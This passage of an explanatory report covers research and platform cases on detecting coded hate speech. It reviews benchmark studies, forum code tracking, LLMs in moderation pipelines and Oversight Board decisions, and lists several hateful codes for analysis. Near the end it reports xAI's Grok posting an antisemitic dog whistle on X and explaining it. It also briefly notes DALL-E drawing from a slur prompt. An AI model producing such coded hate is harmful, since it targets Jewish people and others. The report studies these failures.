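Developers usually test models on fixed benchmarks, whose examples date from when they were collected. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) asked in *Hatevolution* whether a good score on such a benchmark predicts a good score on changing language. They tested 20 models, all of them now old. Most were small open models, but the set also included GPT-4o, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service.

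The first test used about 3,000 labelled Reddit posts, written between 2017 and 2022, from a Singaporean dataset. GPT-4o did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.71 averaged across the yearly scores. Most models were worse at detecting hateful posts from later years but better at recognizing harmless ones. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" as a kind of ham, and miss newer ones, such as "gammon" as a political insult.

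Much of this decline may have a simpler cause, which is that the share of hateful posts in the sample seems to have fallen. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year. If it flagged nothing, its F1 on harmless posts is

2p / (1 + p)

where *p* is the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 then imply that the hateful share dropped from about 50% to 29%. Rarer hateful posts mean lower precision and so a lower F1, even at unchanged error rates. With its 2017 error rates, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.64 on the hateful posts of 2022. That leaves only about a fifth of its decline for changing language to explain. There does seem to be some real deterioration, because GPT-4o's F1 on harmless posts should have risen from 0.74 to about 0.78 and instead stayed at 0.74.

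The second test used 341 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair had the same meaning, but one contained a new word from 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling", so a model should give them the same verdict. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Perspective did so in only 2.9% and also had the best macro-F1, 0.71. Four models never changed their verdict, but three of them gave every sentence the same verdict, and the fourth, a small DeepSeek model, often failed to follow the instructions. Because words like "doomscrolling" aren't codes, this test measures whether unfamiliar vocabulary affects a model's verdict and provides little evidence about whether the model would understand a new dog whistle.

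Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' rankings on these tests with their rankings on four fixed benchmarks. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Fixed benchmark | Yearly test | New-word test |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | −0.19 |
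| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.19 |

Scores on the fixed benchmarks did not predict how models ranked on either test. Seven of the eight correlations are negative, but all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the results don't show that models with high benchmark scores do worse on changing language. For example, the interval for the correlation between HateCheck and the yearly test runs from −0.59 to 0.13.

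The rankings on the fixed benchmarks agreed somewhat better, with an average correlation of 0.36. Di Bonaventura and colleagues see the contrast as evidence that language change makes fixed benchmarks unreliable. But with only 20 models, a single correlation of 0.36 would have an interval from about −0.02 to 0.65, which overlaps with all the intervals in the table.

The yearly scores also give a reason to doubt that time upset the rankings. The eight models that did best on hateful posts in 2017 were still the best eight in 2022, and the top three were in the same order. If changing language had favoured some models over others, their order should have changed more. The Singaporean posts differ from the benchmarks in place and subject as well as date, which may explain the mismatch. Either way, a model's rank on a public benchmark may not hold for a platform's own posts.

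### Following a code from one forum to another

*Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers in Sweden, compares how the meaning of a code changes in two discussion forums. Flashback is known for controversial political debate and has a strong anti-immigrant undercurrent. Familjeliv ("family life") is mostly about parenting and everyday matters.

They followed three expressions. *Återvandring*, or "re-migration", literally refers to people returning voluntarily to their home countries, but as code it means deportation. *Berika*, "to enrich", is a sarcastic way of saying that immigrants commit crimes. "Globalist" can stand for Jews, for opponents of nationalism or for the elite.

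The method measures how close each expression is to its coded meaning:

1. In a survey, 900 Swedes read sentences containing such expressions and replaced each expression with other words that kept the meaning. The researchers picked out the replacements that gave the coded meaning, such as "deportation".
2. A language model converted these replacements into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. The average of these vectors, *I*, represents the coded meaning.
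3. The model did the same for the forum sentences containing the expression. Their average for one forum in one quarter of a year is *w*.
4. The researchers calculated what they call the intensity of the code in that quarter:

intensity = 1 − arccos(sim(I, w)) / π

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If sim is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the intensity is 1 − 60/180, or about 0.67. If people start writing about "re-migration" the way others write about deportation, the angle shrinks and the intensity rises.

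Boholm and colleagues calculated the intensity for every quarter from 2010 to 2024. For "enrich" and "re-migration", changes on Flashback helped predict changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later, but not the other way round. The researchers see this as a sign that dog whistles travel from radical communities to milder ones.

They found no reliable link for "globalist". They suggest this may be because members of Familjeliv already connected the word with antisemitic conspiracy theories and were avoiding it.

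The results show which forum changed first, but they can't show that one influenced the other. Both may have been reacting to the same news, with Flashback reacting faster. The Familjeliv data are also sparse, with only 289 uses of "re-migration" and 122 of "globalist" in the whole period, so the researchers had to fill in values for quarters without examples. The result for "enrich" is the most trustworthy because almost no quarters were missing.

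If the pattern holds for other codes, moderators of a mainstream forum could get several months' warning by watching a more radical one. But the method only works for expressions whose hidden meaning the researchers already know. An earlier Swedish study by some of the same researchers found that general measures of how much a word's meaning is changing could predict shifts toward the coded meaning. An analyst could look for unknown codes by applying such measures to a whole vocabulary, although many of the words that stood out would have changed for innocent reasons.

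### Finding the words that a group favours

Another approach is to look for words that members of a group use unusually often. In *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*, De Kock (2024) developed a method for this by studying the "manosphere", a loose collection of anti-women communities. The study used over 4 million Reddit posts and comments from April to December 2018.

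The method first measures how strongly each user favours each word:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(j | i) / P(j)]

P(j | i) is how often user *i* uses word *j*, and P(j) is how often the word occurs on Reddit overall. Suppose a word makes up 1 in 1,000 of a user's words but only 1 in 100,000 words on Reddit. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. The method sets negative values to zero.

The resulting table is enormous, and mostly empty because most users never use most words. For each month, a model compresses it into a short vector for every user and another for every word. Multiplying a user's vector by a word's vector gives an estimate of how relevant the word is to that user. The method then groups users with similar vectors into five clusters and scores each word by its highest relevance to any cluster in any month. A term that only one faction used, and only briefly, can therefore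 rank high.

De Kock tested the rankings on 1,803 words, about half of which were in-group language. The best version had an average precision of 0.77, meaning that in-group words were mostly near the top. The best earlier method scored 0.68, and a random order would score 0.52. Treating all users as one group instead of clustering them lowered the score to 0.63. Adding information about who talked to whom did not improve the results. The work produced a lexicon of 455 new terms.

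De Kock also found that the usage of in-group terms changed less from month to month than the usage of other words of similar frequency. This may be because using such terms "correctly" shows that members belong. If so, a code's meaning can stay fairly stable while it is in use, and noticing that the code exists is the harder problem.

The test is better evidence that the method finds slang than that it finds dog whistles. De Kock limited it mainly to invented words such as "awalt", an acronym of "all women are like that", because people can more easily agree on whether such words belong to a group. The method also gives each word a single score, so an ordinary word with a coded meaning may not stand out if the group mostly uses it in its ordinary sense.

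People still have to check the candidates. De Kock and colleagues later used the method to propose words for their tests on Incels and Stormfront, and had an expert on each forum decide which to accept.

### Searching outward from known codes

In the *Making FETCH! Happen* task, a system gets a collection of posts and a fifth of the dog whistles in it that researchers already know, and has to find the other four-fifths.

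The researchers used three collections. The first contains about 16,000 Reddit posts from Silent Signals, all of which GPT-4 had labelled as coded. The second contains about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third contains 7 million tweets from 2017 to 2022 and was meant to resemble ordinary social media. But the researchers chose 1 million of those tweets because they contained a term from the glossary, so even this collection probably has more codes than a normal stream of posts.

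Some of the earlier methods place words that occur in similar contexts near one another and list the neighbours of each known code. Others hide a known code in a sentence and have a language model suggest words to fill the gap. The researchers' own system, EarShot, compares whole posts:

1. It converts every post into a vector that represents its meaning and stores the vectors in a database.
2. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, it finds the other post with the most similar vector. The idea is that people who hold the same views will write similar posts even if they use different codes.
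3. It extracts possible dog whistles from the posts it has found. In the version called DIRECT, a language model reads the posts and lists any dog whistles. In the version called PREDICT, a hate speech classifier or a language model first discards posts that seem harmless, and a simpler program then picks out keywords from the rest.

The paper sums up the results by saying that the earlier methods had F-scores below 5% and that EarShot improved on them by 2 to 20 points. The full results differ slightly, because one earlier method reached 5.9% on the Reddit posts. The score is also F0.5 instead of the usual F1:

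F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. This version gives more weight to precision, which the researchers preferred because false suggestions waste a human reviewer's time. The table shows the best results for each collection, in percent.

| Collection | Best earlier method, F0.5 | Best EarShot version, F0.5 | EarShot's precision | EarShot's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
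| Reddit | 5.9 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 56.3 |
| Gab | 1.9 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 2.5 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

EarShot did far better than the earlier methods when every post contained a code. On Twitter, it found about two of the roughly 140 hidden dog whistles, a recall of 1.5%. The same version of EarShot had an F1 score of 2.6% on Twitter, slightly higher than the best earlier method's 2.0%.

A moderator could choose a setting that finds more hidden terms. On the tweets, DIRECT with Llama 3.1 8B found 60% of them, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were right, so someone would have to check more than 100 suggestions for each real code.

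None of the systems found any of the emoji codes. EarShot also missed ambiguous terms such as "Federal Reserve" and generally did worse on recent codes, including "jogger". On Gab, the best version mostly found open slurs, probably because its hate speech filter kept the most explicit posts. Such a filter will also discard many dog whistles because they look harmless.

The hidden terms were new to the systems only in that the researchers had not supplied them. All were already in public glossaries, which the language models may have seen in training. A truly new code would have counted as a wrong answer because it wasn't on the list. For Gab and Twitter, the researchers also identified dog whistles by searching for the text of each term, because they judged most terms distinctive enough to cause few false matches. But Mendelsohn and colleagues, who compiled the terms, warn that most have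 harmless meanings that may be more common than the coded ones.

EarShot used small language models from 2023 and 2024. Current models might do much better at the extraction step, but they would still receive only the posts that the similarity search found.

### The dispute over publishing codes

Mendelsohn and colleagues call their work a "living glossary" and invite the public to add to it. They argue that a fixed list can't keep up, because codes keep appearing and falling out of use. De Kock mentions a study of online support for the Islamic State that relied on a seven-year-old lexicon. Researchers need such lists even when looking for codes that aren't on them, as in EarShot.

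Published explanations may also help the systems that judge harm, since language models can learn codes from them. And public exposure can make a code ineffective, as it seems to have done with "Willie Horton".

The objection is that people who use a code can also read the glossary and switch to a new code, which would leave moderators with a list of abandoned terms. Mendelsohn and colleagues themselves say that codes fall out of use when outsiders become aware of them, and Dunivin and Smaldino's model of covert signaling allows codes to be replaced endlessly.

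There is little direct evidence for either side. None of these studies compares what happened to codes listed in a glossary with what happened to similar unlisted codes. "Willie Horton" shows at most that exposure can end a code. National politicians and news coverage exposed it during and after a presidential campaign, and they reach far more people than a researcher's website. The speech data also don't show whether another code replaced it. The suggestion that Swedish forum users avoided "globalist" is a guess about a word they seldom used. On the other side, "cosmopolitan" has remained in use despite decades of exposure. A term with a respectable ordinary meaning may be easier to keep using than a name like Willie Horton's, which had little other use in politics.

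A researcher could test the objection by recording when a glossary added each term, then comparing the term's frequency and intensity over time with those of similar unlisted terms. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because compilers tend to notice a code when it is most popular, so its use might decline afterwards even if nobody in the group saw the list.

Even if publication speeds up replacement, many of the group's members won't understand the new code at first. Whether moderators gain depends on who learns it faster. EarShot's results on Twitter suggest that automated discovery alone would be slow, which strengthens the objection for codes that only a few outsiders know. The objection is much weaker for a code that newspapers have already explained, since the people who use it learn almost nothing from another listing.

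Tools that find codes can also expose people who write in code to protect themselves, as the EarShot researchers acknowledge. Boholm and colleagues address a related worry, that their methods could help people manipulate political debate. They argue that anyone determined to do so already can. That is a reasonable defence of studying "re-migration", which many Swedes already recognize as code. But it doesn't apply to a tool that could uncover a persecuted group's private language, because the authorities may have no other way of learning it.

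## Coded content on working platforms

A benchmark gives a model every post to judge. On a working platform, software first has to find the post among an enormous number of others, identify its language, and decide whether a person should see it, so a coded post may never reach a model that could recognize the code.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys where language models now fit into this process, which it divides into four stages. The five researchers work at Google, but their paper reviews other people's research and contains no measurements from Google's own platforms.

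| Stage | What the language model does | Weakness the survey reports |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Labels posts and writes artificial examples for training smaller classifiers | Some models flag too little and others too much, and the labels inherit this |
| Detection | Judges difficult cases that smaller models fail to understand | Checking every post would be too slow and expensive |
| Review and appeals | Summarizes evidence and drafts explanations for human moderators | Fluent explanations persuade moderators even when they are wrong |
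| Auditing | Attacks the system to find gaps and checks past decisions for bias | Companies change models without notice, so test results go out of date |

Kath and colleagues say that older classifiers caught open slurs but often missed sarcasm and dog whistles, and they recommend using language models only for such cases. But a smaller, older classifier might treat a post about "cosmopolitan elites" as an easy case, and the post would then never reach the language model.

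Language models have trouble with implied abuse too. The survey cites a study in which the same model rated the same sentence as harmful under one prompt and neutral under another. In another study, models asked to explain toxic posts often cleaned up the offensive wording, which removed the clue a smaller classifier needed to learn.

One remedy in the survey is a database of hostile terms and what they imply, which the system consults when it judges a post. New slang can be added to the database without retraining the system. But a language model builds the database from posts already known to be toxic, so a person or a system must first have recognized the coded language.

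### How one miss could spread

The survey warns of "circular bias", in which a model learns flawed patterns from data it generated itself. It doesn't follow a coded term through the four stages, so the sequence below is an inference. Suppose a platform uses one family of models throughout, and none of them can recognize a new code.

1. A model labels posts containing the code as harmless, and the platform trains its fast classifier on those labels.
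2. The classifier gives new posts with the code low scores, so it neither flags them nor passes them to a larger model.
3. A user who knows the code reports a post. A model summarizes the post for a moderator and gives only the innocent meaning.
4. A model writes test posts for an audit using the codes it knows, and the system passes.

The third step is plausible, given Llama 3.3's smooth mistranslation of an incel post about suicide.

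Whether checks miss the same posts can matter more than how many each one misses. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three checks each miss 30% of coded posts and that a post stays up only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, 2.7% of coded posts (0.3³) stay up, compared with 30% if they all miss the same posts.

A platform can reduce its moderation system's blind spots by using outside knowledge, such as reports from targeted groups or labels from several unrelated models. Moderation systems from different companies disagree widely even about open hostility, so they probably don't share all the same blind spots.

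### A curtain in the colours of a flag

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board as an independent body to review its moderation. The Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but its wider recommendations aren't binding. Its decisions often describe how both software and people handled a post.

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. The text on it said "Curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning", with a heart. The user's profile included the words "I am a transphobe". In *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, the Oversight Board interpreted the post as encouraging transgender people to kill themselves.

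Eleven people reported the post, one of them twice. Meta's software closed ten of the 12 reports without human review. It gave the first hate speech report low scores for severity and virality, and treated later ones as duplicates. Reviewers examined the other two reports, which users had filed under the suicide policy, and found no violation. Another reviewer rejected an appeal. Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case, and also disabled the account because of earlier violations.

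The Board overturned Meta's original decision on January 16, 2024, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Post in Polish targeting trans people*. Meta told the Board that its reviewers had strictly applied the internal guidelines, under which an attack on a flag normally counts as an attack on a concept, which Meta allows. It later reasoned that concepts can't hang themselves, so the post had to be about people.

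Experts told the Board that the curtain did not appear to be a recurring code, so a glossary would have been little help. A system would have had to work out the meaning from the flag, the pun and the high suicide risk among transgender people. Even then, it might have left the post up if it followed the same guidelines as the reviewers.

In *Polish Post Targeting Trans People*, Meta agreed to clarify its public rules on calls for a group's suicide. The Oversight Board also wanted reviewers to treat a flag as a reference to the group it represents when a post contains an attack. Meta promised only to assess that idea, and warned that relying on flags without other clues could lead it to remove legitimate speech.

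### Symbols with more than one use

The Oversight Board's June 2025 decision *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* covered three Instagram posts that Meta had referred to the Board. Two posts used the Odal rune, an ancient letter that the Nazis adopted. The third used the Kolovrat, a kind of swastika popular with neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans.

| Symbol | What else was in the post | Meta's decision | Board |
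|---|---|---|---|
| Kolovrat | "Slavic Army" across a woman's face covering, and a caption about Slavic pride | Remove | Agreed, with a minority against |
| Odal rune | Photos of a woman with a swastika on her necklace and a rifle and "Defend Europe" on her shirt | Remove | Agreed |
| Odal rune | Drawings of the rune around a sword, a quotation from the writer Ernst Jünger, and prints for sale | Leave up | Agreed |

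Meta told the Board that it sorts such symbols into three lists. The first is very short and contains notorious symbols that break the rules by default. The second is much longer and contains symbols that people mostly use in connection with a banned group or ideology, such as the Kolovrat. Ordinary reviewers remove these too, unless the context is acceptable, such as political discussion. The third, also very short, contains symbols with common innocent uses, such as the Odal rune. Specialists assess these and generally remove them only when the context points to a banned ideology.

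Sorting symbols this way limits false alarms only if Meta knows how people use each one. Meta told the Board that it had never systematically audited either short list, and the Board found that Meta's enforcement data weren't detailed enough.

The Kolovrat post dated from 2016 and stayed up until Meta chose to refer it more than eight years later. The decision doesn't record what automated systems did with any of the three posts. A classifier may have missed the Kolovrat, or a reviewer may have seen it and allowed it.

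The Board's members also disagreed about the Kolovrat post. The majority thought the post glorified white nationalism. The minority objected to assuming that Slavic pride, which also has cultural and historical meanings, implies white nationalism. All the members knew what the symbol could mean, so a better decoder wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

In its response, also titled *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations*, Meta agreed to explain more clearly what it counts as a "reference" to a banned group. It said it would assess whether the Board's other three recommendations were feasible, including regular audits of the lists and an alert for surges in wrongful removals. Software compares new uploads with Meta's banks of known images, and an alert already warns staff when a stored image starts matching a lot of harmless content.

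### Emojis that software noticed and left up

The Oversight Board case closest to the controlled tests is *Emojis Targeting Black People*, decided in February 2026. A Facebook user in Brazil posted a film clip of two men arguing over who owns a monkey. Text on the clip presented the men as Barcelona and Real Madrid competing for young Brazilian footballers, and the caption was a monkey emoji. On Instagram, someone commented on an Irish anti-racism video, using monkey emojis for Black people and looking forward to "glorious fun" in the street. Twelve people reported the Facebook post and 62 reported the Instagram comment.

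Meta already knew this code. Its policy specifically bans comparing Black people to apes, and its guidance for reviewers lists the monkey emoji.

Meta's automated systems flagged both posts as possible violations. A classifier then judged the Brazilian post harmless and took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't identify the language as English with enough confidence. When the users who had reported the posts appealed, human reviewers left both up. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews and misapplied guidance, along with a technical fault that sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. It removed both posts in July 2025, after the Board selected them, and the Board confirmed that they broke the rules.

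A typical benchmark would have captured only the classifier's mistake about the Brazilian post, because it supplies the text in a known language and has no appeals or faulty queues.

Meta's policies also make it easier for coded posts to stay up. Meta focuses its classifiers on explicit hate to avoid wrongful removals. Since January 2025, it has generally removed hateful posts only after reports from users or partner organizations, with exceptions such as countries in crisis. Someone therefore usually has to recognize the code and report the post, but insiders who like the message won't report it and outsiders may not notice the code.

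Meta now uses large language models for a second opinion on enforcement decisions, mainly about content that other systems have flagged for removal. It did not use them in these two cases. This check can prevent the mistaken removal of a ham radio operator's "88", but it does little to find coded posts that the first system did not flag.

Removing every monkey emoji would be a poor solution. The Board looked at the 150 most popular public posts with the emoji on each platform and found mostly animal videos, memes and pranks. In discussions about Black people, some users dehumanized them, some commented on racism, and some who appeared to be Black used the emoji jokingly about themselves. Still, emojis are often used for abuse. The Board cites a study of tweets sent to footballers in 2020, in which 29% of the racially abusive messages took the form of emojis.

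In *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle*, updated in April 2026, Meta accepted the Board's recommendation to audit its training data. It said the data already included emojis across languages and that it generally updated them every day. It also said it would consider sharing its findings with the Board, but confidentially.

Meta's response also makes part of the inferred chain of misses more plausible. The training data for its classifiers will include samples of content that its more advanced AI has acted on. Meta also says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it is using AI to help measure how common violating content is. These statements leave unclear whether the same family of models does both jobs. If it does, a code unknown to those models could be missing from both the training examples and the estimate of what moderation has missed. Meta's classifiers are also trained on user reports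 and human decisions, which could correct such a gap.

### A chatbot that used a code and explained it

Deployed AI systems can also write coded hate. On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok commented on X about a person it identified by the surname Steinberg. According to CBS News, Grok accused the person of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." PolitiFact links the phrase to an antisemitic meme that people use in response to Jewish surnames.

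When users asked what it meant, Grok called the remark a nod to a "pattern-noticing meme" about people with such surnames, often Jewish, in far-left activism. The chatbot could state the coded meaning, but whatever safeguards xAI had did not block the post. Far-right users noticed quickly. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, commented that "incredible things are happening", Michigan Public reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

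xAI deleted several posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts on X. It later blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had been active for 16 hours, according to the statement KOST 103.5 quoted in *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, as Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. On that account, Grok was probably copying a code from the posts around it.

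A fault lasting 16 hours may not fully explain Grok's behaviour. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that the behaviour wasn't new and that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times, according to *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (Axios, 2025). The fault couldn't explain any antisemitic uses that came before it. But the phrase is also ordinary English, so the count alone doesn't show how many uses were antisemitic.

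Grok also praised Hitler that day, so its safeguards failed on open hatred too. The incident is therefore not evidence that coded hate gets past them more easily than open hate.

Image generators can show a similar gap between what they explain and what they do. In informal tests, OpenAI's DALL-E explained why a slur was offensive but still drew a person when given the slur as a prompt. Boicel (2024) calls these tests "not scientific" in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*. The filters in CuRSE-Bench were weak in general, so their results provide little evidence about coded images in particular.

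In a later Facebook case, *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's original decision to leave up a digitally created picture of a Jewish man laughing with the devil. The caption openly accused Jews of blackmailing politicians, so a moderator didn't need to decode anything. The Board also didn't identify the program that made the picture, so the case isn't evidence about any particular generator's safeguards.

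### What the case records leave out

The Oversight Board selects its cases, and Meta selected the three symbol posts for it. A user's complaint about a coded post reaches the Board only if the user recognizes the hostility, reports the post and appeals after Meta leaves it up, so the best-hidden codes are the least likely to be reviewed this way. Chatbot incidents also become public only when someone notices them, and Grok's were unusually easy to notice because it posted in public and explained its posts.

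Even a large collection of such cases wouldn't give an error rate. Calculating one would require estimates of how many coded posts a platform hosts, how many of those it removes, and how many harmless posts it removes by mistake.

Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. That figure doesn't show what share of its removals were wrong or how much violating content it missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people post 100 billion items and Meta removes 100 million, half of them wrongly. Meta would then have wrongly removed only 0.05% of all content, but its precision would be 50%.

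Meta's estimates of how common violating content is depend on who labels the samples. Its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes to their workflow. Reviewers who don't know a hateful code would label posts containing it as harmless, which would make the estimate for hate too low.

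The Board also asked Meta to track how common attacks on particular groups are, including antisemitic and Islamophobic content. Meta declined, citing limited resources. It promised data on the accuracy of its enforcement but had not supplied any when the Board ruled on the picture of the devil in June 2026.

Meta is testing AI moderation tools built on large language models, Bloomberg Government reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it plans to introduce the tools over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation. It also says they can interpret changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. Meta gives no results for coded hate, but its early results in other areas include 5,000 extra scam attempts stopped per day, more than twice as many detections of adult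 sexual solicitation as human reviewers made, and 80% fewer user reports of high-profile impersonation.
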